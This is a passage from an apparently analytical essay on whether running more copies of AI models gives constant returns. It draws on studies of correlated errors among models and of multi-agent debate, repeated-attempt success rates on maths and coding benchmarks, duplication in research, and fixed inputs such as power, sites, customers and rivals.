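Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three question sets contained 724 difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and accounting, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 1,017 hard arithmetic word problems. Teams had up to 30 agents. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice, and the team's answer was the most common final answer.

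Before revising, agents in the *debate* condition saw the other agents' answers and reasons. In *self-correction*, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. In the *noise* condition, they saw answers that agents had given to other questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the effective number mainly by the variety of a team's answers. On this measure, a team that agrees completely counts as one agent, and a team that splits evenly between two answers counts as two. These are the results for 30 agents running Qwen2.5-7B:

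| Condition | Mixed subjects | Graduate science | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Self-correction | 1.21 | 1.29 | 6.10 |
| Noise | 1.37 | 1.76 | 6.44 |

Under debate, the effective number levelled off near 1.2 on both multiple-choice sets and near 1.8 on arithmetic. The researchers modelled the correlation as c × N^(−β), where N is the team size. When β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. Every debating team had a β near 0. Estimates of c and β from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for larger Qwen2.5-7B teams with an average error of 5.5%.

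The figures above 6 for arithmetic are misleadingly high because most of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers. If we instead apply the formula to the correlation in whether agents were right or wrong, the 30 agents count as about 1.1 after debate and 1.4 in the other two conditions. Teams solved about 10% of the arithmetic problems before any revision, 28.2% after self-correction and 26.4% after debate, so revising helped, but seeing the other agents' answers did not add to the gain.

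Yet individual agents did learn from debate. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, 8.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.5% from right to wrong. But agents moved towards whichever answer was most common. After debate on graduate science, all 30 agents agreed on 76% of the questions. They agreed on a wrong answer for 48% of all questions, so when they were unanimous, they were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

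Low variety is a problem here because accuracy was also low. A team that always agreed on the right answer would count as one agent by this measure too, but it would not need more variety.

Among debating teams, only mixing the three models raised the fitted limit, from 1.2 to 1.9 on mixed subjects, from 1.2 to 1.8 on graduate science and from 1.7 to 2.9 on arithmetic. I trust the direct measurements more, because the formula's predictions for mixed teams had an average error of 27%. The measured values for mixed teams of 30 were only 1.34, 1.27 and 2.25, respectively.

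All of these models are small or light by current standards, and the researchers tested a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own. The evidence on size suggests that copies of larger models agree more. Debating teams of Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B version, had effective numbers between 1.03 and 1.24. Some of that agreement may occur because a better model reaches the right answer more often.

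### Different models, similar errors

If copies of one model share its errors, a company might use models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

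Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company or with the same basic design. They were also more alike between accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. One reason may be that accurate models no longer make the easy, scattered mistakes, so their remaining errors fall on questions with one tempting wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, a vote among them would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right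 71.8% of the time. In two similar tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli therefore looked separately at sentences on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models. By a rough estimate, ten people would count as four to six.

Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

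*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.52 between five models' votes, which would make them worth 1.6 independent models. But models also agree when they are all right, so this correlation doesn't isolate shared mistakes, and five perfect models would have a correlation of 1.

### Where shared errors do damage

Besides having copies vote, companies have them check one another's work. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its tasks, and a checker misses one error in ten. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 1% of tasks still contain an error after checking. But if half of the errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, so 5.5% of tasks still contain an error.

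Repeating the check with the same model adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

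A model that grades others also tends to overrate those that share its errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because the grader marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three models' errors have the same variance, the models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, at which three forecasters count as 1.9 to 2.5.

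Redundancy, keeping a spare in case the original fails, depends even more on independence. If two copies each fail with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two copies each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they fail together about once in 200.

A job market has the same structure if applicants treat each employer as a backup for the others. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

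Shared errors also make advisers disagree less often, so people who take disagreement as a reason to look more closely, as many do, get fewer warnings. In simulations for *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 independent advisers who were each right 70% of the time visibly disagreed on about 95% of questions. With the strongest correlation simulated, they disagreed on about 63%. Correlation also made it more likely that all 14 were wrong at once.

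When instances work on separate tasks, correlated faults don't reduce average output, because nobody combines the answers. Suppose each of 1,000 instances completes ten tasks on a normal day but loses 1% of its days to some fault. Average output is 9,900 tasks a day, and doubling the instances and tasks doubles it to 19,800. Correlation changes only how the losses are spread over time. If the faults are independent, roughly ten of the original 1,000 instances are down on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If the faults are shared, all 1,000 instances stop on three or four days a year and work on the rest.

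Constant returns therefore still hold on average. Whether the company should care about the bad days depends on how much harm they do. A translation service can catch up the next morning, but a hospital that relies on the instances to watch patients can't. Because the instances' faults aren't independent, doubling their number doesn't spread this risk.

Shared errors are at least easier to repair. Once an engineer learns why one instance misapplied a tax rule, the same correction works for all of them, and the company knows what to look for in their past work. A hundred accountants who had each misunderstood something different would have to be corrected one by one.

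### Varying the copies

An operator can vary its copies, most easily by using the randomness that models already have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, summarises a study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote over five answers from the same model was right 74.7% of the time. Letting the five agents debate after giving their first answers lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

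Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a limit on what discussion can add. If all agents start with the same information, their messages can't contain any further information about the answer. Discussion may still help a model make better use of what it has, but so may generating more answers or reasoning for longer, and these did at least as well in most of the fair comparisons in *PACE*.

Operators can also give each copy a different prompt. Kohli found that rewording the question, reversing the order of the options or raising the randomness hardly changed the effective number, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. But each change applied to all nine models at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every copy gets its own prompt. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested this and found that different personas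 and different models each improved results. Two agents that differed in both did better than 16 identical ones. If one of the added models was more capable, some of that gain came from its ability rather than from variety. Li and colleagues also gave their agents different personalities, and accuracy still fell when the teams grew too large.

Giving copies different evidence seems more promising than giving them different instructions. For example, a search of the current tax code can provide information about a repealed rule that a persona can't. In *AgentFugue* (2026), one to eight copies of the same model answered difficult questions by searching the web and sharing what they found. Their searches remained varied, and the results improved with more copies under every tested method of choosing a final answer. The test used only 100 questions, and copies that share a search tool can still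 rely on the same misleading page.

Dividing the evidence among copies isn't enough if they can't combine it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent had only part of the evidence its team needed, and the teams that debated did worse than random guessing among four options.

The most thorough variation changes the weights, by further training or by using different models. It can help even when all the models learn from the same text, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues found. How much variety a company gains also depends on how many variants it has. Bertalanič and Fortuna extend the formula to teams made up of groups. For a very large team divided equally among G variants, the effective number approaches

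1 / (ρ₁/G + (1 − 1/G)ρ₂)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between copies of the same variant and ρ₂ the correlation between copies of different variants. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, the limit is 2 with one variant, 3.8 with five and never more than 5. Adding copies of an existing variant can't raise the limit at all.

Variants also cost more to run. Erdil gives the example of a chip that works most cheaply with 250 requests at once. A company with 250 requests could fill one chip. If it split them among five variants, it would need five chips with 50 requests each, and every token would take five times as much chip time. A company with millions of requests can fill its chips even with five variants, but it still has to train, test and update five models.

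A variant may also be worse at the job. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) shows that adding a below-average agent improves a team's output only if the team is good enough at selecting answers. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and a third is right 60% of the time, choosing one of the three answers at random lowers accuracy to 73%.

For separate tasks, that loss usually outweighs the benefits of variation, unless the company needs protection against all its instances stopping at once. Variation is more useful for checking. In the earlier example, a checker with the same weights left errors in 5.5% of tasks. If the company replaces it with a weaker model that misses 30% of errors of every kind, errors remain in only 3% of tasks. Even if the weaker model shares half of the original's misconceptions and misses 30% of all other errors, errors remain in 4.75% of tasks, which is still slightly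 fewer than with the more capable checker.

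## Results that are worth having only once

A computer factory's second thousand machines are as useful as its first thousand, because different people buy them. The same is true of much of what AI instances produce, since different customers need answers to different questions. But once somebody has proved a theorem or written a payroll program, doing it again from scratch adds little, even if the second version is just as good.

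### Ten games or one game

In a Twitter debate with Kimball, Sam Vega asked whether adding programmers to a software project is a case of decreasing returns to scale. Kimball answered in Supply Side Liberal that there are two ways to count the output.

One way to measure output is to count the copies a company sells. Writing the program is then a fixed cost, the same for one copy as for a million. Suppose 10 programmers can write a game in 12 months, using 120 programmer-months of work, while 30 programmers can write it in 6 months, using 180. The faster schedule raises the fixed cost by 50%. Since each extra copy spreads a larger fixed cost, returns to scale in copies increase even more strongly than on the slower schedule.

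The other is to count different programs. Kimball points out that the replication argument applies only to identical items, and a company needs to write each program only once. His claim that ten times the input produces ten games in the time it takes to write one therefore depends on treating different games as equivalent. In the example, 100 programmers in ten teams could write ten games in 12 months, but the argument gives no reason to think they could write one game in five or six weeks.

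Treating the games as equivalent also assumes that ten will earn ten times as much as one. They will earn less if the company has one excellent idea and nine mediocre ones, or if people who buy one game are less likely to buy another.

### The same discovery in two countries

In Romer's example of two identical, isolated economies, both make the same discoveries in the same order, so one country's engineers could stop work without any loss to the world. The two countries could gain a great deal from contact because designs are nonrival, whereas in classical trade theory identical countries gain nothing from trade. If they shared their discoveries, the two groups of engineers could work on different problems, which would double the effective resources for research.

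Because the second economy is a perfect copy, its factories double the world's production of goods, but its research is useless to the world because it only repeats the first economy's results. Trammell (2026) draws the same contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress, because two teams that do the same work produce mostly worthless repetition.

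AI models already repeat one another's discoveries. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with first getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematical problem. Geby Jaff got a solution shortly afterwards, and in Epoch's tests three models solved it at least some of the time. All these solutions together give mathematicians only one more solved problem than they had before.

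Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory can expose a mistake, and a second proof may use a better method. But these benefits shrink quickly with further repetition, and a proof that a computer has already checked hardly needs confirmation.

### The duplication exponent

Real research lies somewhere between full repetition and none. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe the output of research with a formula that, in simplified form, is

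new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. The duplication exponent, λ, is above 0 and at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the flow of new ideas. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra effort repeats what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes".

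| λ | Effect of doubling effort | Effect of ten times the effort | Effort needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | × 1.58 | × 32 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 | × 4 |
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | × 5.62 | × 2.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 2 |

Jones and Williams distinguish accidental from deliberate duplication. Two researchers may improve inkjet printers in the same way without knowing of each other, or two firms may knowingly race to develop a faster chip because only the winner gets the patent.

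A single firm may not notice the duplication. Suppose λ is 0.75, and a firm that does 1% of the world's research doubles its effort. If firms make discoveries in proportion to their effort, its own discoveries increase by 99.5%, so it appears to have constant returns. But the world's discoveries increase by only 0.75%, because other firms would have made about a quarter of the firm's additional discoveries anyway. Jones and Williams find that, at this value of λ, firms that took duplication into account would spend 25% less on research.

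Estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams derive a lower bound from the formula

λ = return on research × research spending as a share of output ÷ productivity growth

They use cautious figures of 30% for the return and 2.2% for the share. With productivity growth of 1.25% a year, these imply that λ is at least about 0.5. They doubt the economist Samuel Kortum's earlier estimate of about 0.2 because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

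*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines many published estimates and also gets an average of about 0.2. It finds some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals favour certain results. Estimates tend to be higher when researchers measure effort by labour, possibly because some additional spending goes into higher pay instead of more research.

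Duplication is a separate problem from ideas becoming harder to find. Jones describes a model with no duplication, where doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at any given moment, but each improvement still takes more effort than the last. He cites estimates that research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research achieves, typically falls by about 5% a year. Even if copies never repeated one another's work, they would therefore reach the harder problems sooner.

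### Dividing the problems

The estimates are based on people in competing firms and countries, who often don't know what the others are working on and sometimes race each other on purpose. A company that runs all the copies can tell each one what to work on, so I don't expect 0.2 or 0.5 to apply to it.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising problems, and each copy can solve one in a month. If 500 copies choose at random, some choose the same problem, and together they solve about 394 different ones. A thousand copies solve about 632. Doubling the copies multiplies the results by 1.61, so λ is 0.68. If the company assigns every copy its own problem, 500 copies solve 500 and 1,000 copies solve 1,000, so λ is 1. If every copy starts with the problem at the top of the same list, they all solve that one, and λ is 0, as in Romer's two economies.

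Assigning problems to copies works only while there are problems left to assign. If the first thousand copies take them all, the second thousand would have nothing to do, because the supply of problems has become the fixed factor. A company also can't always divide research neatly, because it may not know what the problems are until it has solved earlier ones, and somebody has to fit the partial results together. Trammell calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a missing parameter in models of technological development.

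### Many attempts at one goal

Sometimes there is only one problem that matters, such as a particular proof or a break-in to a particular computer. Each copy can then make its own attempt, and the owner needs just one to succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

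1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that p is 0.3, and that a group of copies makes one attempt each per day until one of them succeeds.

| Copies | Average successes on the first day | Chance of at least one that day | Average days until a success | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 3.33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 51% | 1.96 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 76% | 1.32 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 97% | 1.03 | 10.3 |
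| 20 | 6 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 20.0 |

Doubling the number of copies doubles the average number of successes, so the copies have constant returns in the ordinary sense, but their owner can use only one success. The second copy adds 21 percentage points to the chance of getting at least one, and the tenth adds 1.2.

Ten copies working at once are only about three times as fast as a single copy that keeps trying, and they use three times as many attempts. The extra speed may be worth paying for if there is a deadline. Suppose the owner has only one day, success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $50. The sixth copy adds just over $50 of expected value and the seventh adds $35, so the owner should stop at six, even if unlimited copies are available at the same price.

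When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, returns take longer to diminish. With a 1% chance per attempt, two attempts have almost exactly a 2% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 9.6% chance. Doubling the attempts stops nearly doubling the chance only once the total chance is substantial. A hundred attempts have a 63% chance, and two hundred have 87%.

### Easy problems and impossible ones

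The formula overestimates the benefit of more attempts when some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, for which the formula gives 51% after two attempts. The actual rate after two attempts is 42% on average, and no number of attempts can solve more than half of the problems. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever the chance varies between problems, the formula applied to the average gives only an upper bound, and the success rate levels off at the share of problems that the model can ever solve. The same reasoning applies to a single problem if copies with the same weights may share a misconception about it.

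In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 29 game-development tasks. It solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 in at least one of the first two, and 18 in at least one of all three. If every task had been equally hard, its first-attempt success rate would have led to about 22 solved tasks after three attempts. But Astra solved ten tasks every time, eight once or twice, and 11 never. More attempts could help reliably only with the eight tasks it solved once or twice.

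An older model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern on 48 difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each of two runs but only eight different ones in total, so both runs solved the same four. If all the problems were equally difficult, two such runs should have solved about 11 different ones. The runs used different software, which may partly explain why each solved problems the other didn't.

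*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites more encouraging studies, in which repeated attempts raised success on hard mathematics and software tasks to nearly 100%. This is possible when a model has at least a small chance of solving almost every problem and gets enough attempts.

The formula also assumes that the owner can recognise a success. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but many tasks have no such test. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), four models had to find the place on a screen that an instruction referred to. Taking eight answers instead of one raised the chance that at least one was correct by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. But choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. The correct place often appeared just once or twice among the eight, so it was rarely the central one.

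Where quality is a matter of degree, extra attempts improve the best result by less and less. Suppose a company needs one advertisement, and the quality of its drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 100. On average, one draft scores 50, the best of two scores 67, the best of ten 91 and the best of twenty 95. The company gets these gains only if someone can tell which draft is best.

### Moving on to the next problem

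An owner with many goals can avoid much of the loss. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) count how many different problems a model solves with a given number of attempts. One strategy is to keep trying each problem until the model solves it, then start the next. In their illustration, with eight problems and 120 attempts, the model uses up its remaining attempts on a very hard third problem and never reaches the other five.

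How badly this strategy does depends on how many problems are nearly impossible. In the case the researchers consider typical of language models, the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of attempts raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, doubling the attempts solves only about 1.41 times as many problems.

Their alternative is to try every problem once, drop the solved ones, and repeat. A failure suggests a problem is hard, so the next attempt is better used on one the model hasn't tried. They prove that this is the best strategy at any budget if attempts are independent. As long as there are new problems of the same kind, the number solved grows in proportion to attempts, so the owner has constant returns again. In tests on programming, mathematics and real software faults, the strategy needed fewer attempts and less money to solve the same number of problems.

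### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI has tested this with real discoveries. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of the 652 open problems on a website he runs. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so successes were easy to recognise.

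Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, and it solved five in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Astra's successes were as follows:

| Problem | Completed attempts | Successes | Different arguments | Cost of each success |
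|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | 3 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | 3 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $617 |

So fourteen successful attempts produced five results. The count of different arguments is provisional because mathematicians have only begun to study the proofs. All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 14 successes would probably have covered about a dozen conjectures.

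The increase from two solutions to five is an imperfect measure of what repetition achieves, because the later attempts had larger budgets and varied software, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Problems 548 and 571 each cost more than $300 to solve, so a larger budget may have mattered more than another try. Epoch also did not count attempts that technical failures cut short.

Epoch also initially calculated Astra's costs in the original run using another model's prices, which were about half Astra's own, so attempts that reached the intended $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Epoch left this out of the score because it exceeded $300. Under the higher limit that actually applied, Astra solved three conjectures on the first try, and the run cost about $37,000. On those figures, about six times the spending solved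 1.7 times as many conjectures.

Spending the $220,000 on new problems might have achieved much more. At $300 each, it would pay for about 730 first attempts. At the original success rate of two in 68, these would solve about 22 problems, although a rate based on two successes is very uncertain. But Bloom's list had only 68 conjectures, and there may not be 730 open problems of similar interest.

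A conjecture can still be solvable after repeated attempts have failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch's attempts, so a different model or method can succeed where more of the same attempts would probably have kept failing.

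With twice the chips and twice the money, Epoch could have run twice as many attempts in the same time, which would be constant returns in work done. The number of solved conjectures would not have doubled, because some of the new attempts would have solved problem 74 again, and many others would have gone to conjectures that Astra had little or no chance of solving.

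## What stays outside the copy: sites, power, customers and rivals

A company listing a data centre's inputs will include the chips and the electricity, but may overlook a nearby substation with spare capacity or the river that cools the building, because it never had to buy them. When it wants to build a second centre, it may not find another site with both.

### Places that nobody can copy

Lipsey points out that economists mostly apply the replication argument to manufacturing, which is a small and shrinking part of most rich economies. A mining company that buys a second set of machines has to dig somewhere else, where the seam may be thinner. No two shops in a city have the same location, and farmers face a milder version of the problem. High-tech firms often benefit from being near related firms, so their costs rise with distance from the centre of the cluster.

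Before the steam engine, mine owners drained coal mines with pumps powered by horses turning a capstan. Horses could have supplied any amount of energy given enough room, but only so many fit around one pithead, the top of the mine shaft. According to Lipsey, the cost per horsepower rose long before the space ran out, because more horses were harder to coordinate at work and during shift changes. An owner who bought twice as many horses, with twice the harness and fodder, would not have pumped twice as much water, a limit that the steam engine overcame.

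A data centre with a fixed grid connection is in much the same position. If the connection carries 100 megawatts and the company's chips already use all of it, a second set of chips at the same site adds almost nothing. The company can look for another site with an equally good connection or replace its chips with ones that do twice as much work per megawatt. Such chips would be a reconfiguration, like the steam engine, and the replication argument doesn't imply that anyone can make them.

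A fixed supply doesn't limit expansion while part of it is idle. Lipsey describes firms that share infrastructure, such as a road. As long as the road has spare capacity, each firm can expand without slowing the others, but once it is full, everyone's deliveries take longer. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) lists land, location, energy connections and specialised chips among the things that may stay scarce when AI makes other production cheap. In its model, however, a fixed stock of chips keeps earning its owners extra income only if demand is high enough that the chips' capacity limits what people can do. A company's first few copies may therefore go smoothly because they use up spare capacity, so their success is weak evidence that a tenth copy would go as well.

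A second centre may also push up the price of electricity. Kimball, on Supply Side Liberal, treats this separately from returns to scale, because returns to scale concern quantities and a more expensive megawatt still runs as many chips. Physical returns fall if the second centre makes the inputs less useful. If both centres take cooling water from the same river and the first returns it warmer, the second needs more power to cool the same number of chips. Twice the inputs then give less than twice the output, whatever the price of power.

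### Taking inputs from someone else

In the comments on Supply Side Liberal, Patrick Julius proposed "planets" as the last factor of production and added that getting more of them might be prohibitive even in the long run. Economists define the long run as a period long enough for a firm to change all its inputs.

Romer called fixed supplies a "red herring", because one activity can take its inputs from another. The world has a fixed amount of land, yet a farmer can double a farm by buying the field next door. Similarly, an AI company could take over the grid connection of a closed smelter.

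Romer was arguing against theories in which every firm takes prices as given. If doubling all inputs, including designs, more than doubles output, a firm can't afford to pay each input the value of what its last unit adds. That is true whether or not anyone could double the world's land, so the reply serves his purpose. How far an operation can grow also depends on how much of the supply it already uses. To double, an operation that uses a share s of a fixed supply must take s/(1 − s) of what everyone else uses.

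| Share it uses now | Share of everyone else's supply it must take to double | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 11% | 3 |
| 25% | 33% | 2 |
| 40% | 67% | 1 |
| 60% | More than all of it | 0 |

For an operation with 0.1% of the electricity supply, Romer's reply holds in practice as well as in theory, because the operation's growth makes almost no difference to anyone else. If an operation with 25% doubled its power, it would take a third of the electricity that everyone else uses, and those other users probably include chip factories, construction firms and its own customers. It would therefore run into problems well before it reached the limit, because doubling its power would reduce the supply of something else it needs.

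Supplies can grow, but usually not as fast as a successful operation. Suppose an operation uses 1% of a country's electricity and doubles its use every year. If the total supply grows by 2% a year, the operation will use half of it after about six years. If the supply grows by 15% a year, it will take only about a year longer. Both rates come from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which assumes that energy demand grows by 2% a year without AI and 15% with it.

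An investment boom might increase the electricity supply faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He estimates that if AGI existed, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, even with investors competing to build machines. A company that could double its chips in one year would spend much of those four years waiting for power.

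### The same customers

A second centre may also have to sell to the first centre's customers. Suppose a company can charge $1.50 for a task, minus 5 cents for every thousand tasks it sells per hour. At 10,000 tasks an hour, the price is $1 and the company earns $10,000 an hour. If it doubles its output, the price falls to 50 cents and it still earns $10,000.

If each task costs 40 cents to produce, doubling output reduces the company's profit from $6,000 an hour to $2,000. Its most profitable output is 11,000 tasks an hour, so it should grow by only 10%, even though it has constant returns and can get all the inputs it wants. Supply Side Liberal likewise explains that the size of a firm with increasing returns is limited by the fall in its price as it sells more. If the second centre could serve another country with the same demand, the company would have twice the customers as well as twice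 the chips, and its profit would double.

In some businesses the limit is people's time. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* lists human attention among scarce things. A company that publishes twice as many articles doesn't double the hours people spend reading, and sending the same people twice as many sales messages may only lead them to install a filter.

More customers can also make a product more valuable. Lipsey gives the example of a telephone company that can connect each new subscriber at the same cost, but whose service is worth more to each subscriber when there are more people to call. Suppose every subscriber would pay one cent for each other subscriber they can reach. A network of 1,000 people is then worth about $10,000, and two separate networks of that size are worth about $20,000. Connecting them raises the total to about $40,000. The same could happen with a service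 through which many firms' AI instances deal with one another. Setting up a second service for a separate group of users of the same size would double the total value, but adding those users to the first service would more than double it.

Instances may also depend on services that other people run. Suppose a public records office answers at most 1,000 queries a second, and the first operation already sends 800. A second, identical operation can get only 200 answers a second, so the two together complete 1.25 times as many searches as the first did alone. When two halves of one company shared a data store, the company could give the new half its own, but it can't set up a second public records office. With permission it could copy the records, though somebody would have to keep the copy up to date.

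### Rivals

For many chains, Lipsey argues, costs put no limit on size. A motel or fast-food chain has central costs, such as advertising and menu research, that it can spread over any number of outlets. If those costs are X, and each of n outlets produces q units at a cost of c, the total cost per unit is

c + X/(nq)

which keeps falling as n grows. Other chains have the same advantage, and a chain usually stops growing because it can't take more business from them.

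AI companies may be in the same situation. Suppose developing a model costs $1 billion a year, and each data centre completes a billion tasks a year at 50 cents each. With two centres, a task costs $1 on average, and with four it costs 75 cents. A rival with the same costs has the same reason to expand. If both companies go from two centres to four, each lowers its cost per task, but together they need buyers for eight billion tasks a year instead of four billion.

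Some work is valuable only if it outdoes a rival's. Suppose two firms compete for $1 million of sales, which they win in proportion to the amount of advertising their instances produce. With equal amounts, each gets $500,000. If one firm alone doubles its advertising, its sales rise to about $667,000. If the other firm doubles too, each gets $500,000 again but spends twice as much on advertising. In both cases, the firms' instances produced advertisements at constant returns to scale.

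Rivals may also respond by buying up chips or asking a regulator to intervene. But competition can also encourage growth. Binder expects countries and companies with automated industries to reinvest most of what they produce to avoid falling behind. If output doubles every year, a competitor with a two-year lead produces four times as much. He also expects that if one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another.

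### When the whole economy copies itself

The world economy can't take inputs from some other activity, so it can double only the inputs it can produce. It can already produce machines, buildings and power stations, but it can't manufacture adult workers. Many growth economists argue that AI would remove this exception. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, describes labour as gradually becoming an input that investment can increase. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, output becomes a linear function of computing power and labour. Both models assume constant returns to scale, so neither is evidence for it. Restrepo states the assumption in slides with the same title as his paper.

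Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, offers an early and simple model in which output is

A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs multiplies output by only 1.71. Hanson assumed diminishing returns so that the economy would grow at a steady rate instead of accelerating. The 0.23 needed to bring the sum to 1 could equally be the exponent of a fixed factor such as land.

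He supposes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year. While people do all the labour, output grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until another dollar spent on them earns as much as a dollar spent on ordinary computers. Labour and computers then behave like one input with an exponent of 0.27, and the growth rate is

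(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%

At that rate, output doubles every 18 months.

Most of this growth depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give 1%/0.23, or 4.3%, which is the growth rate the economy had before. People could still build any number of machine workers, but each would have less land or other fixed resources to work with. If the exponent of the fixed factor were 0.05 instead of 0.23, growth would be 20% a year even with constant computer prices. If the exponent were zero, the economy would have constant returns and could grow through reinvestment alone.

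Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out a case with constant returns in which investment can increase both labour and capital, and technology stands still. Output grows by more than 30% a year if the computing and electricity for one machine worker cost no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

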